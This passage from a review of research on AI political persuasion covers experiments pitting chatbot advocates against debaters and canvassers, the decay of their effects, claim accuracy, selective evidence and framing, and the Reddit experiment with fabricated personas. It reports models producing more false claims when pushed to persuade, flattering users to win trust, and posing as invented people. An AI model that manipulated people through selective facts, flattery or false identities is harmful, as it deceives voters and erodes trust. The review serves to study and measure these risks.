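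To look for an explanation, the researchers had an LLM rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Under the plain instruction, GPT-5 often urged people to do something, such as call their state representative. Opinions changed more in conversations with more of this urging, but not in those with more numbers and named sources. The urging may not have caused the change, because a chatbot may suggest a phone call in response to signs that the person has already changed their mind. Still, the result suggests that an instruction that worked best for the models of early 2025 may be a poor choice for a later model.

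Both of these studies asked about policies, on which many people have loose opinions. Preferences between candidates may be harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models across elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and found that conversations with AI could shift voters' preferences. They also concluded that facts mattered, because the models were less persuasive when forbidden to use them. Chen and colleagues question that test, because a ban on facts may make a model worse at conversation in general. They also point out that Lin and colleagues compared their results with adverts from earlier experiments, which had different participants and settings.

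### Skilled human persuaders

Campaigns also persuade people through conversation, sometimes with great skill. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI advocates with human persuaders who typed to participants through the same website. They did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debating champions, and the best of the skilled groups could win prizes of up to £1,000.

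| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion contest | About three hours of conversations during the contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues and did about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
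| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The contest winners had come through four rounds against more than a thousand rivals. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and the debaters included four world champions. The AI advocates, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, moved opinions by about 13 points on average and led on all ten issues. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with an AI advocate ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with human persuaders, depending on the group.

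The researchers also estimated an effect for each human persuader, since averages could hide a few people who matched the AI advocates. None beat the AI average of 13.9 points in the first two experiments. The most persuasive, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points.

#### Coaching the debaters

The researchers wanted to see whether debaters could learn from the AI that beat them, as chess players have learned from computers. They invited the debaters back and gave them a tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener's opinion. The debaters could also see what the AI advocate would have written at any point in those conversations, read its instructions and practise against it.

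After two four-hour coaching sessions, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more factual claims. Their effect on opinions rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. They trailed the AI advocates in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and by 4.1 points afterwards. They had copied some of what the AI did, but their typing speed still limited them.

#### Slowing the AI down

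The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while an AI advocate's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. To find out how much of AI's lead came from this difference, the researchers added an AI advocate with shorter, slower replies. They told the models to write about 51 words, and the software waited about 92 seconds before each reply, with some random variation.

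The models did not follow the instruction on length very closely, and some kept writing too much while others wrote too little. The researchers therefore set each model a new target every day, using this formula:

new target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

The new target length is (E − pM) ÷ (1 − p), where E is the average length the researchers wanted, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already collected. For example, if they want an average of 51 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first half of the conversations, the new target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words. If the model then averages 42 for the rest of the experiment, its overall average will be 51. In the end, the slowed advocates averaged 55 words.

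The slowed advocates did no better than the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6) and fell 4.2 points short of the AI advocates that wrote freely. People talked with them for as many exchanges as before, so AI's lead does not come from keeping people in the conversation longer. Participants thought the slowed advocates made weaker arguments and taught them less, but ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell only about half as far. The slowed advocates also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, which suggests that claim density explains much of the lead.

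The test changed length and speed together, so it can't show which matters more. It does show that, sentence for sentence, these AI systems did not argue better than champion debaters. They appear to win by fitting far more argument into the same conversation, so their lead should depend on the setting. A campaign chatbot that sends short text messages may have little advantage over a good volunteer, while a general assistant that answers in several paragraphs would keep its full advantage.

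The experiment's rules may also have held the human persuaders back. The website blocked copying and pasting, to stop them from using AI-written text, and they could not type while waiting for an answer. Outside the experiment, a volunteer with a file of prepared replies could send more than the debaters did.

#### Giving money

The last experiment measured donations, because changing an answer on a scale requires no sacrifice. Participants talked with either an AI advocate or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The AI advocate had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, using concrete facts.

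Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI advocate raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more. The sums are too small to show how people would decide on a large donation, let alone a vote, and the canvassers could not use their voices or faces. The experiment does show that AI's advantage extends from reported opinions to giving money.

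### How long the effects last

A campaign cares about the effect on election day, which may come weeks after a conversation. In the first of the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again after one month. The effect of a conversation with GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, and the effect of reading a written message had fallen from 6.1 to 3.0, so the conversation's clear advantage had almost disappeared. This matters because the case for alarm relies on conversation being far more persuasive than the leaflets and posts that campaigns already produce. In a second round of GPT-4o conversations on a wider set of issues, the effect fell from 9.0 points to 3.8.

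The follow-up to the 2026 study covered a longer period, with a median of ten months. By then, the AI advocates' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI advocates still led by 1.5 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 2.4), less than a third of their initial lead.

At the follow-up, AI advocates had kept 14% of their effect, compared with 5% for human advocates. Hackenburg and colleagues had reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster. Psychologists have found that people hold on to a new opinion for longer when they have thought hard about the arguments, and long messages that arrive within a second leave little time for that. The researchers had not included the follow-up in their preregistered plan, so earlier results could have influenced their choices about it, but the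 drop in persuasive effect is far too large for that to explain.

The effect on donations did not last. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 bonus, and neither the AI advocate nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants donated.

These results are more useful to a campaign that can time its conversations. A conversation the day before a vote may keep most of its effect until the polls open, while one in the spring would have little left by November. It isn't clear from any of the follow-ups how quickly the effect falls in the first few days. Opponents can also time their messages, and voters hear the most from all sides in the last week. Timing isn't a problem for a general assistant, since people may return to it throughout a campaign. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or each conversation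 only restores what has faded since the last.

### Paid volunteers who may want to please

Nearly everyone in these experiments had signed up to answer questions for money, so they may have been unusually willing to talk about politics with a stranger and take the arguments seriously. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted the 2025 results to match the UK population in age, sex and education, they hardly changed. The researchers also cite earlier work in which experiments on paid online workers and on nationally representative samples gave similar patterns of results. In the 2026 study, AI's lead was statistically clear in 45 of the 49 participant groups examined, and it held among people taking part for the first time.

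These replies are good evidence that AI's lead over people is not limited to one kind of volunteer. They are weaker evidence for the size of the effect, because adjusting for age or education can't show how people who would never have started the conversation would respond. The researchers accept that such people may respond differently. The 10 or 13 points are best read as the effect on someone willing to listen for about ten minutes.

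A second objection is that participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Someone who has just listened to a long case for rent caps, and then sees the same question about them again, can easily guess the hoped-for answer. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that such politeness should fade, and that effects that last for months are hard to explain by it or by careless answering.

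This reply shows that part of the change was real, but not how much. The 11 points that disappeared could have been genuine changes of opinion that faded, polite answers that people saw no reason to repeat, or a mixture. The wish to please is less likely to have distorted the comparison with human persuaders, because participants did not know which kind of partner they had, so it should have raised the scores of both. People also give up more when they donate money than when they move a slider, although donating from a bonus the researchers had just given them could also be a way to please the researchers.

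These results may also apply beyond text. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) recruited 616 people in the UK, most of whom spoke aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The researchers told some versions of the model to hold one of these positions, but did not tell them to persuade anyone. The versions on both sides moved opinion toward their positions, and the one that held that feminism has not gone far enough moved it more.

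A version with no assigned position also moved people in that direction, which suggests that a slant from training can influence people even when nobody has asked the model to argue for anything. No participants typed, so the experiment cannot show whether speech persuades more than text.

### What result would settle the question

The experiments leave little doubt that a conversation with an AI advocate can move a willing listener by several points on the same day. Researchers still dispute how much of this effect lasts until a vote among people who weren't paid to listen. To test this, they could invite ordinary voters to talk with an AI advocate as often as they liked during a real campaign. Weeks or months later, a seemingly unrelated survey would ask the voters how they voted and what they thought. This would remove most of their reason to give answers that please the researchers, and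 would show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

Such a test has to be very large, because small effects are hard to tell from chance. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is 16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)². If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points and the lasting effect is 2 points, each group needs 16 × (25 ÷ 2)² = 2,500 people. If only one in ten invited voters accepts, the average effect across everyone invited shrinks to 0.2 points, and each group would need 250,000 people.

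People who decline to talk to an AI advocate make its effect harder to measure. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by inviting everyone and then randomly assigning those who accept to either talk with the advocate or chat about a neutral topic. The comparison then covers only people who were willing to talk, and multiplying the result by the share who accepted gives the effect on everyone invited. Adding a third group that talks with human canvassers would show what a campaign gains by switching to AI.

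If regular users' opinions still differed from the control group's by 5 points or more several months later, both the alarmed and the hopeful views would be right about how strongly AI advocates persuade. If the difference stayed at 1 or 2 points however often people talked to the AI, the sceptics would have the better case, except in very close elections.

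## Selective evidence, framing and false claims

AI advocates may persuade by fitting more facts into a conversation than people can. Whether this informs or manipulates voters depends on whether the facts are true and which facts the advocate leaves out. Researchers have checked the accuracy of hundreds of thousands of claims by AI advocates but have hardly measured what the advocates omit.

### Counting claims

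Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims an advocate makes in one conversation. "Rents here rose by 6% last year" counts, but "tenants deserve better" does not. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract every such claim from the advocates' 668,823 messages, which gave 466,769. A version of GPT-4o with web search looked up each claim and rated its accuracy from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50.

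To test this method, the researchers hired two professional fact-checkers to examine 198 of the messages. The AI's claim counts closely tracked the fact-checkers' counts (a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match), and so did its accuracy scores (0.84). But all 198 messages came from one model, and the researchers chose them to cover a wide range of accuracy. Very accurate and very inaccurate messages are easy to tell apart, so the match would probably be weaker in an ordinary batch.

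The researchers assigned their eight instructions at random, so they could compare average claim density and opinion under each one. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 percentage points of persuasion (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.38). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to supply facts and evidence, and fewer than 10 under other instructions.

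Random assignment rules out the explanation that easily persuaded people drew more claims out of the advocate. It does not isolate the effect of the number of claims, because an instruction also changes other things about a conversation. The reward model, which chose the most promising of several drafts, made open models 2.3 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims account for about 0.35 points of that gain. The rest presumably came from something else in the replies, such as better-chosen claims.

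#### The 2026 result

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared claim density with persuasive effect across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI advocates. The number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89), while the number of accurate claims predicted 75% (R² = 0.75). If listeners responded only to true claims, the number of accurate claims should have predicted persuasion at least as well as the total number did. The researchers conclude that the number of claims seems to drive persuasion, whether or not the claims are accurate.

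These figures describe group averages, so claim density does not predict 89% of how far any one person moves. With only 13 groups, chance could also explain part of the gap between 0.89 and 0.75.

Each additional claim seems to add less than the one before. At 0.30 points per claim, the rise from 12 claims in conversations with the slowed-down AI advocates to 37 in the others should have added 7.5 points, but the actual difference was 4.2. The data fit better if each doubling of the number of claims adds a similar amount, here about 2.6 points.

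Even after coaching, the champion debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI advocates, which made more than twice as many. A good debater's claim may therefore be more persuasive than an AI advocate's.

The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so length alone does not explain the pattern. A confident tone does not explain it either, since the AI advocates used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders. The pattern may not extend from opinions to actions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action.

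### More persuasion, less accuracy

Most of the advocates' claims in the 2025 experiments were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of them above 50 for accuracy, and the average score was 77. But accuracy fell in the conditions that made advocates most persuasive.

The instruction to supply facts, which was the most persuasive on average, led some models to get more facts wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had this instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share was 56% compared with 70% in one experiment and 72% compared with 82% in another. Changes in post-training followed a similar pattern:

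| Change in post-training | Change in share of accurate claims (points) | Change in persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version instead of August 2024 | −12.5 | +3.5 |
| Open models, with a reward model choosing replies | −2.2 | +2.3 |
| Open models, after imitating persuasive conversations | +4.9 | +0.3 (could be chance) |

Newer models were not always more accurate. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for a small open model. The share for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier, was about 13 percentage points lower.

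The conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, across all conversations. Listeners in the first group therefore heard about seven inaccurate claims instead of one, but also about 16 accurate claims instead of five.

#### Do false claims persuade?

The false claims may have made these advocates more persuasive, or they may have been a side effect of producing so many claims. The researchers tested this by telling one large open model, Llama3.1-405B, to use made-up information. This raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points compared with the ordinary instruction to supply facts. The persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. Across all the experiments, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive once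 the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

Both results suggest that false claims are a side effect. A model that has to produce 25 facts in ten minutes may run out of facts it can recall reliably and fill the gap with guesses. The experiment with made-up information is a weak test, though, because the model made up little more than it already did. It can't show how well an advocate would do with one well-chosen lie, such as a false report that the rival candidate has withdrawn.

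Listeners mostly did not notice inaccuracy. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false, with a correlation of 0.05. People's sense that they had learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. An advocate therefore loses little by making false claims unless somebody checks them.

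### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for the effect of claim density, and say that their data can't distinguish between them. The simplest is that each claim gives the listener another reason, so each one shifts opinion a little. This is close to how rational persuasion should work, as long as the claims are true and give a fair picture.

Another possibility is that most claims don't affect a given listener, but a longer list is more likely to include one that does. For example, if each claim independently had a 10% chance of striking a listener as important, the chance that at least one did would be 41% with 5 claims, 72% with 12 and 98% with 37. This would explain why extra claims matter less and less. But if so, advocates with personal data about their listeners should have been able to pick the right claims, yet the data added very little.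 Perhaps the advocates knew too little about their listeners to choose well.

Listeners may also treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without weighing any of them. Ten trivial facts could then persuade as well as ten important ones. This comes closest to manipulation, because the advocate would gain from a mental shortcut regardless of the quality of its evidence.

### What happens without facts

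*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested the role of information by removing it from conversations meant to talk people out of conspiracy theories. In the first experiment, 1,290 US adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. An AI system summarised the belief in one statement, and each person rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. They then discussed it with GPT-4, which argued against it, and rated the statement again. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

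| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard: the AI argues with evidence and reasons | 10.9 |
| The AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| People know beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| People are told that they are debating the AI | 11.9 |
| The AI persuades without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

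Only the ban on evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. Under this ban, GPT-4 still said the theory was false but relied on stories, analogies and emotional appeals. It often asked people to think of those affected, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

When the researchers told GPT-4 to inform rather than persuade, it did much less to build rapport but offered about as much evidence, and there was no detectable difference in how far beliefs fell. In the spoken conversations about feminism, a model with no assigned position also moved opinion.

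The short replies contained about a third fewer claims than the standard ones, 17.7 instead of 26.2, with no detectable loss of persuasion. This could be consistent with the findings on claim density, because the experiment was too small to reliably detect differences below about 6 or 7 points. If each doubling of claims adds 2.6 points, as the 2026 data on political opinions suggest, cutting claims by a third would reduce persuasion by only about 1.5 points.

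The second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, compared a conversation with a single message that answered each person's stated reasons. The message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect. Costello and colleagues suggest that the right counterevidence may matter more than a large amount of it.

The ban on facts also removed sources and reasoning, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Conspiracy theories are an easier subject than most political questions, because an advocate arguing against a false theory usually has the better evidence. But in a debate about rent caps, both sides can find accurate facts. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, so the appearance of strong evidence may be enough to persuade people.

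### How true statements mislead

A truth constraint would limit an advocate to accurate claims, but the advocate could still choose which ones to make. A simple calculation shows how much that choice can matter.

Suppose voters are arguing about a claim, H, that a job-training scheme raises employment. Twenty imperfect studies have tested the scheme. Each study has a 0.7 probability of favouring H if H is true, and a 0.4 probability if H is false. Eight of the studies favour H and twelve do not. A listener who knows none of this starts with a 50% belief in H.

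Using Bayes' rule, the listener multiplies the odds of H by the probability of the evidence if H is true, divided by its probability if H is false. A favourable study multiplies the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.4 = 1.75, and an unfavourable one by 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5. This assumes that the studies are independent.

A listener who sees all twenty studies gets

1.75⁸ × 0.5¹² ≈ 0.021

which means odds of about 1 to 47, or a 2% belief in H. The evidence as a whole counts heavily against the scheme.

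Now an AI advocate for the scheme describes five of the favourable studies, all accurately. A listener who takes them for a fair sample gets

1.75⁵ ≈ 16.4

which means odds of about 16 to 1, or a 94% belief in H. The listener has heard five true statements and made no mistake in the arithmetic. Their error was to assume that the advocate picked the studies without regard to their results.

A listener who knows that the advocate shows five favourable studies whenever five exist should consider how likely it is that at least 5 of the 20 studies favour H. This is almost certain if H is true, but still about 95% likely if H is false. The odds of H therefore rise only by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, which moves the listener's probability for H from 50% to 51%.

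This listener has avoided being misled but has learned almost nothing, and is still far from the 2% that the full record supports. A warning that the advocate is one-sided protects people from being misled by its evidence, but doesn't give them the evidence it left out. In one experiment in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, some people read that the AI had instructions to make them agree, or disagree, with the position under discussion. The 51% listener has this kind of knowledge about the advocate, which the 94% listener lacks.

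Real people do not calculate this way, and in experiments their opinions move far less than from 50 to 94. But they err in the same direction, and the error gets worse on subjects with a large literature. If there were 200 studies of the scheme, an advocate could almost certainly find five favourable ones even if H were false. A volunteer might need an afternoon to do this, but an LLM could do it in seconds.

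### The economics of selective disclosure

Economists have studied speakers who can't lie but can stay silent. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Paul Milgrom considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it. Buyers know this, so they treat silence as a sign of bad news. A seller whose news is slightly better than the worst possible therefore gains by revealing it. Buyers then think even less of sellers who stay silent, which gives the next seller a reason to speak, and so on until sellers have revealed almost everything.

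The same logic applies to the job-training scheme. If the listener knows that there are 20 studies and that the advocate could have shown any of them, they should assume that every missing study is unfavourable. If the advocate shows five favourable studies, the listener infers that the other 15 went against H, and their belief in H falls to about 0.05%. The advocate would do better to show all eight favourable studies, but the listener would then infer that the other 12 were unfavourable and arrive at 2%, the same belief as if they had seen all 20.

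This protection depends on the listener knowing how much evidence exists and believing that the advocate has access to it. Few voters know how many studies there are of any policy. A campaign chatbot may have only the material its campaign supplied, so its silence may mean that it has nothing more to show. People also tend to be too trusting. In laboratory games, Jin, Luca and Martin found that players who received no information were not suspicious enough of the silence, so players with bad news could gain by keeping quiet (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021).

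An opposing advocate can help listeners who are not suspicious enough. If the other side shows its five best studies, a listener who takes all ten at face value multiplies the odds by 1.75⁵ × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.51 and ends up at 34%. That is much better than 94%, but still far from 2%, because giving both sides equal time makes lopsided evidence look fairly even. The listener reaches 2% only if each side shows everything it has.

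#### Choosing which evidence to produce

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a speaker can gain even when the listener knows exactly how the speaker produced the evidence. In the paper's example, a judge believes a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty and will convict if that probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run and must report its result honestly.

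The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, and does so in 3 of 7 cases if the defendant is innocent. It points to guilt with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. When it does, the chance of guilt is 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 50%, just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of the time, even though the judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty.

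The judge's beliefs are correct on average, since the judge puts the chance of guilt at 50% in 60% of cases and at zero in the rest, which averages 30%. The prosecutor gained by designing a test that moved the judge just far enough to convict. A campaign can do something similar by commissioning a study or poll that is likely to give a useful result and supplying that result to its chatbot. Reporting the result honestly does not remove the advantage, because the campaign gained it when it chose what to measure.

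### Framing

An advocate can also influence people by how it words the facts, without leaving any out. In the best-known demonstration, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same certain option as one under which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it.

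Some framing uses two descriptions that mean the same thing. Political framing more often changes the emphasis, for example by discussing a housing policy as a question of fairness instead of cost. This is closer to selective evidence, since discussing fairness leaves less time to discuss cost.

In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher and colleagues had about 300 Democrats and Republicans discuss political questions with an older LLM that had a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no added slant. One task was to divide a city's extra money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. In one conversation, the conservative version shifted attention from education and welfare to safety and veterans, and in another the liberal version did the opposite. People's decisions moved towards the slant of the model they had used, even when it opposed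 their own party. The versions differed in their arguments as well as their emphasis, so the experiment can't show how much of the change came from framing.

The moral reframing that Hackenburg and colleagues tested is a more direct case of framing, and it persuaded less than the instruction to supply facts. But the reframing also led the models to make fewer factual claims, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of framing from the effect of facts. A test that isolated framing would give two groups the same facts in the same order and change only the wording. LLMs make such tests easy to run because they can produce many versions of a text without adding or removing a fact.

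### Measuring what is missing

Fact-checkers would rate each of the five studies in the worked example as fully accurate. A system that scores claims one at a time, like the one Hackenburg and colleagues used, would rate the advocate 100% accurate, although the advocate had raised its listener's estimate from 50% to 94% when the evidence supported 2%.

Computer scientists who study misinformation have begun to look for omissions, mostly in news. *Beware of deception* (2023) defines a half-truth as a partly true statement that deliberately leaves out details that would greatly change its meaning. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) cites research showing that deleting parts of a real news story can be enough to turn it into misinformation.

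*Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) identifies eight common types of omission in news. An article may leave out the consequences of a policy, the figures needed for a comparison, or the views of people it affects. The rent-cap chatbot's failure to mention the fall in construction would count as omitting consequences. Real news also leaves things out, and in this study it simplified complex issues more often than fake news did. An omission does not prove deception, since every account leaves out most of what is known.

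Tools for finding omissions usually need a fuller text for comparison. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) examines the headline and image that people see on social media before they click on an article. Its dataset records cases where this preview gives a different impression from the full article. Several openly available AI models often missed the difference because they failed to compare the two. A small model trained to make the comparison matched or outperformed one about 30 times its size.

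There is no full article to compare with a private conversation with an AI advocate. Someone has to decide what the complete record contains, and in politics that decision is open to dispute. Where there is a clear body of studies, a simple measure would compare the share of favourable studies in the conversation with the share in the record. In the worked example, these are 100% and 40%, a gap of 60 percentage points. Where there is no agreed record, researchers can still compare a model's answers to matching questions about each side, but this will not reveal facts the model omits for both.

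#### Selection before the conversation starts

An assistant that searches the web can give a one-sided answer because its sources are one-sided. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026), researchers gave LLMs arguments for only one side of a disputed question, and the models' answers moved towards that side. The content of the arguments explained the shift, even though their number varied. The researchers tested only LLMs and leave open whether the same arguments would also convince people.

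*VoteGEO-Bench* (Zhang and Xiao, 2026) examined the sources that four AI systems from OpenAI and xAI cited when answering election questions in the week before Japan's February 2026 lower house election. News organisations supplied the largest share of citations, at 46% to 61% depending on the system. Another 25% to 44% came from sites that candidates, parties or other organisations run themselves, and only 1% to 3% came from independent institutions such as government agencies. Interested parties could therefore easily edit many of the pages behind the answers.

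The researchers then rewrote single web pages to see whether a chosen party would appear more prominently in the answers. Better organisation and stronger argument raised the party's prominence more than adding statistics or quotations did. Telling the system the voter's party had a larger effect than rewriting, changing a party's prominence by up to 11.6 points. Zhang and Xiao counted mentions whether they were favourable or not, and no voters took part, so the effect on opinion is unknown.

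### How to isolate the effect of selection

None of these experiments shows how much AI advocates gain by choosing among true facts. Every advocate in the studies by Hackenburg and colleagues argued for one side, so there is no balanced advocate for comparison. The accuracy scores in those studies can identify false claims but not an unfair selection of true ones.

In a direct test, experts from both sides would first agree on a set of accurate claims for and against each policy. Participants would then talk with one of three AI advocates, all limited to the same number of claims and the same reply length. One would draw on both sides in proportion to the evidence, one would use only favourable claims, and one would mix false claims with the favourable ones. A control group would talk about a neutral topic.

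Comparing the balanced and one-sided advocates would show how much selecting evidence adds to the effect on opinion, and comparing the one-sided and false-claim advocates would show how much lying adds. If the balanced advocate moved opinion by 8 points and the one-sided advocate by 10, most of the one-sided advocate's effect would come from information a fair speaker could also have given. If the figures were 1 and 10, almost all of it would come from selection. The result could depend on the subject, so researchers would need to include some policies on which the evidence is evenly split and others on which it clearly favours one side.

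They should also ask people what share of the studies they think supports the policy. Two people can reach the same opinion for different reasons, so this question would show whether the one-sided advocate had given its listeners a false picture of the evidence. Telling some listeners how the advocate chose its claims would test whether people can correct for that selection, as the listener in the worked example does in moving from 94% to 51%.

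Another version could test why claim density persuades by comparing an advocate that restates three facts in twelve ways with one that offers twelve different facts. If both persuade equally well, listeners are responding to the number of claims rather than to what they learn from them.

Such a study would be large but feasible. Detecting a difference of 2 points would again take about 2,500 people per group, but researchers can reduce this number by adjusting for the answers people gave before the conversation. If those answers predict three-quarters of the variation in the final ones, each policy would need about 625 people per group. Getting both sides to agree on the bank of claims would probably be harder than recruiting the participants.

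## Apparent authority, and whether labels and warnings weaken it

People who can't tell an advocate's true claims from its false ones have to judge the speaker instead. An AI advocate can gain unearned authority by sounding confident, seeming neutral, or inventing a personal history. Disclosure rules such as those in the EU's AI Act assume that people think more critically about a message when they know an AI produced it.

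Experiments support that assumption only in part. Telling people that an AI wrote a message has made almost no difference to how much it persuades them. Telling them that the AI has an agenda has weakened persuasion in conversations, by a quarter in one study and by up to half in another. A warning about bias had no detectable effect when people were writing with the AI's help.

### Confidence and presumed neutrality

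LLMs write fluently on almost any subject, and their wrong answers usually sound as assured as their right ones. Companies add to this impression of expertise. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) cites a launch announcement that credited Anthropic's Claude with "graduate level expert reasoning".

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, compared how readily people accept answers from an AI and from another person. Participants answered puzzles about physics, probability and logic, then discussed some of them with an adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer. The first time the adviser disagreed with them, 83% of those talking with GPT-5 switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those talking with another participant. The researchers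 did not tell anyone whether the adviser was an AI, but 94% of the people who had GPT-5 guessed correctly afterwards. GPT-5 also wrote messages about four times as long as the human advisers' and probably knew the subjects better, so apparent authority does not explain the whole gap.

The presumption that an AI is neutral is harder to measure, but people seem quick to make it. In 2026, researchers found that 11 leading models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than human respondents did. According to The Transmitter, participants trusted the flattering answers more, and often called flattering models "objective" or "fair" when the models were only echoing them. An assistant could therefore earn a reputation for fairness by agreeing with its users on most things, and its owner could use that reputation to promote a position on a single issue. In the puzzle experiments, flattery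 was the technique most closely associated with changing people's answers.

### The Reddit experiment

An AI advocate can also claim personal experience it never had. The University of Zurich researchers who secretly posted on r/changemyview did this in 1,783 AI-written comments over about four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Besides the rape survivor and the trauma counsellor, their accounts included a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Vice's *AI chatbots secretly ran a mind control experiment on Reddit* adds that a separate bot scanned users' profiles to help tailor the replies. The researchers reviewed the comments before posting them, as Willison (2025) notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, so people approved the false identities.

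Readers can look up a statistic, but they can't check a stranger's claim to have been raped, and few would question it. A false biography therefore makes an argument harder to challenge as well as more moving.

On r/changemyview, people who post an opinion award a "delta" to a comment that changes or seriously challenges it. The researchers counted these deltas and found AI comments three to six times as persuasive as human ones, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*.

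Critics objected first to how the researchers had obtained the result. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, because it deceived people who had not consented. The researchers replied that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes both sides. The moderators also argued that the study was unnecessary, since OpenAI researchers had already studied persuasion with data from the forum without experimenting on its members, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). The university opened an investigation, and the researchers decided not to publish.

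The researchers had shared a preliminary write-up but did not publish the study, so the figure never went through peer review. Even if it were right, it would be hard to interpret. A delta does not show how far someone's opinion moved, and it comes from a person who has asked others to argue with them. Some human commenters on the forum are probably not trying hard to win one. The AI accounts also combined fluent writing, tailoring and false identities, so their success doesn't show how much the false identities contributed. A cleaner test would give the same argument to different readers with and without the false biography, and tell all of them the truth afterward.

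### Labels that name the author

A label on those Reddit comments would have ended the pretence, but it is less clear that labels help when an AI openly offers an ordinary argument. Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message, with factual errors corrected by hand, in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as salaries for college athletes. They told one group that the message came from an expert AI model, another that it came from a policy expert, and a third nothing about its author.

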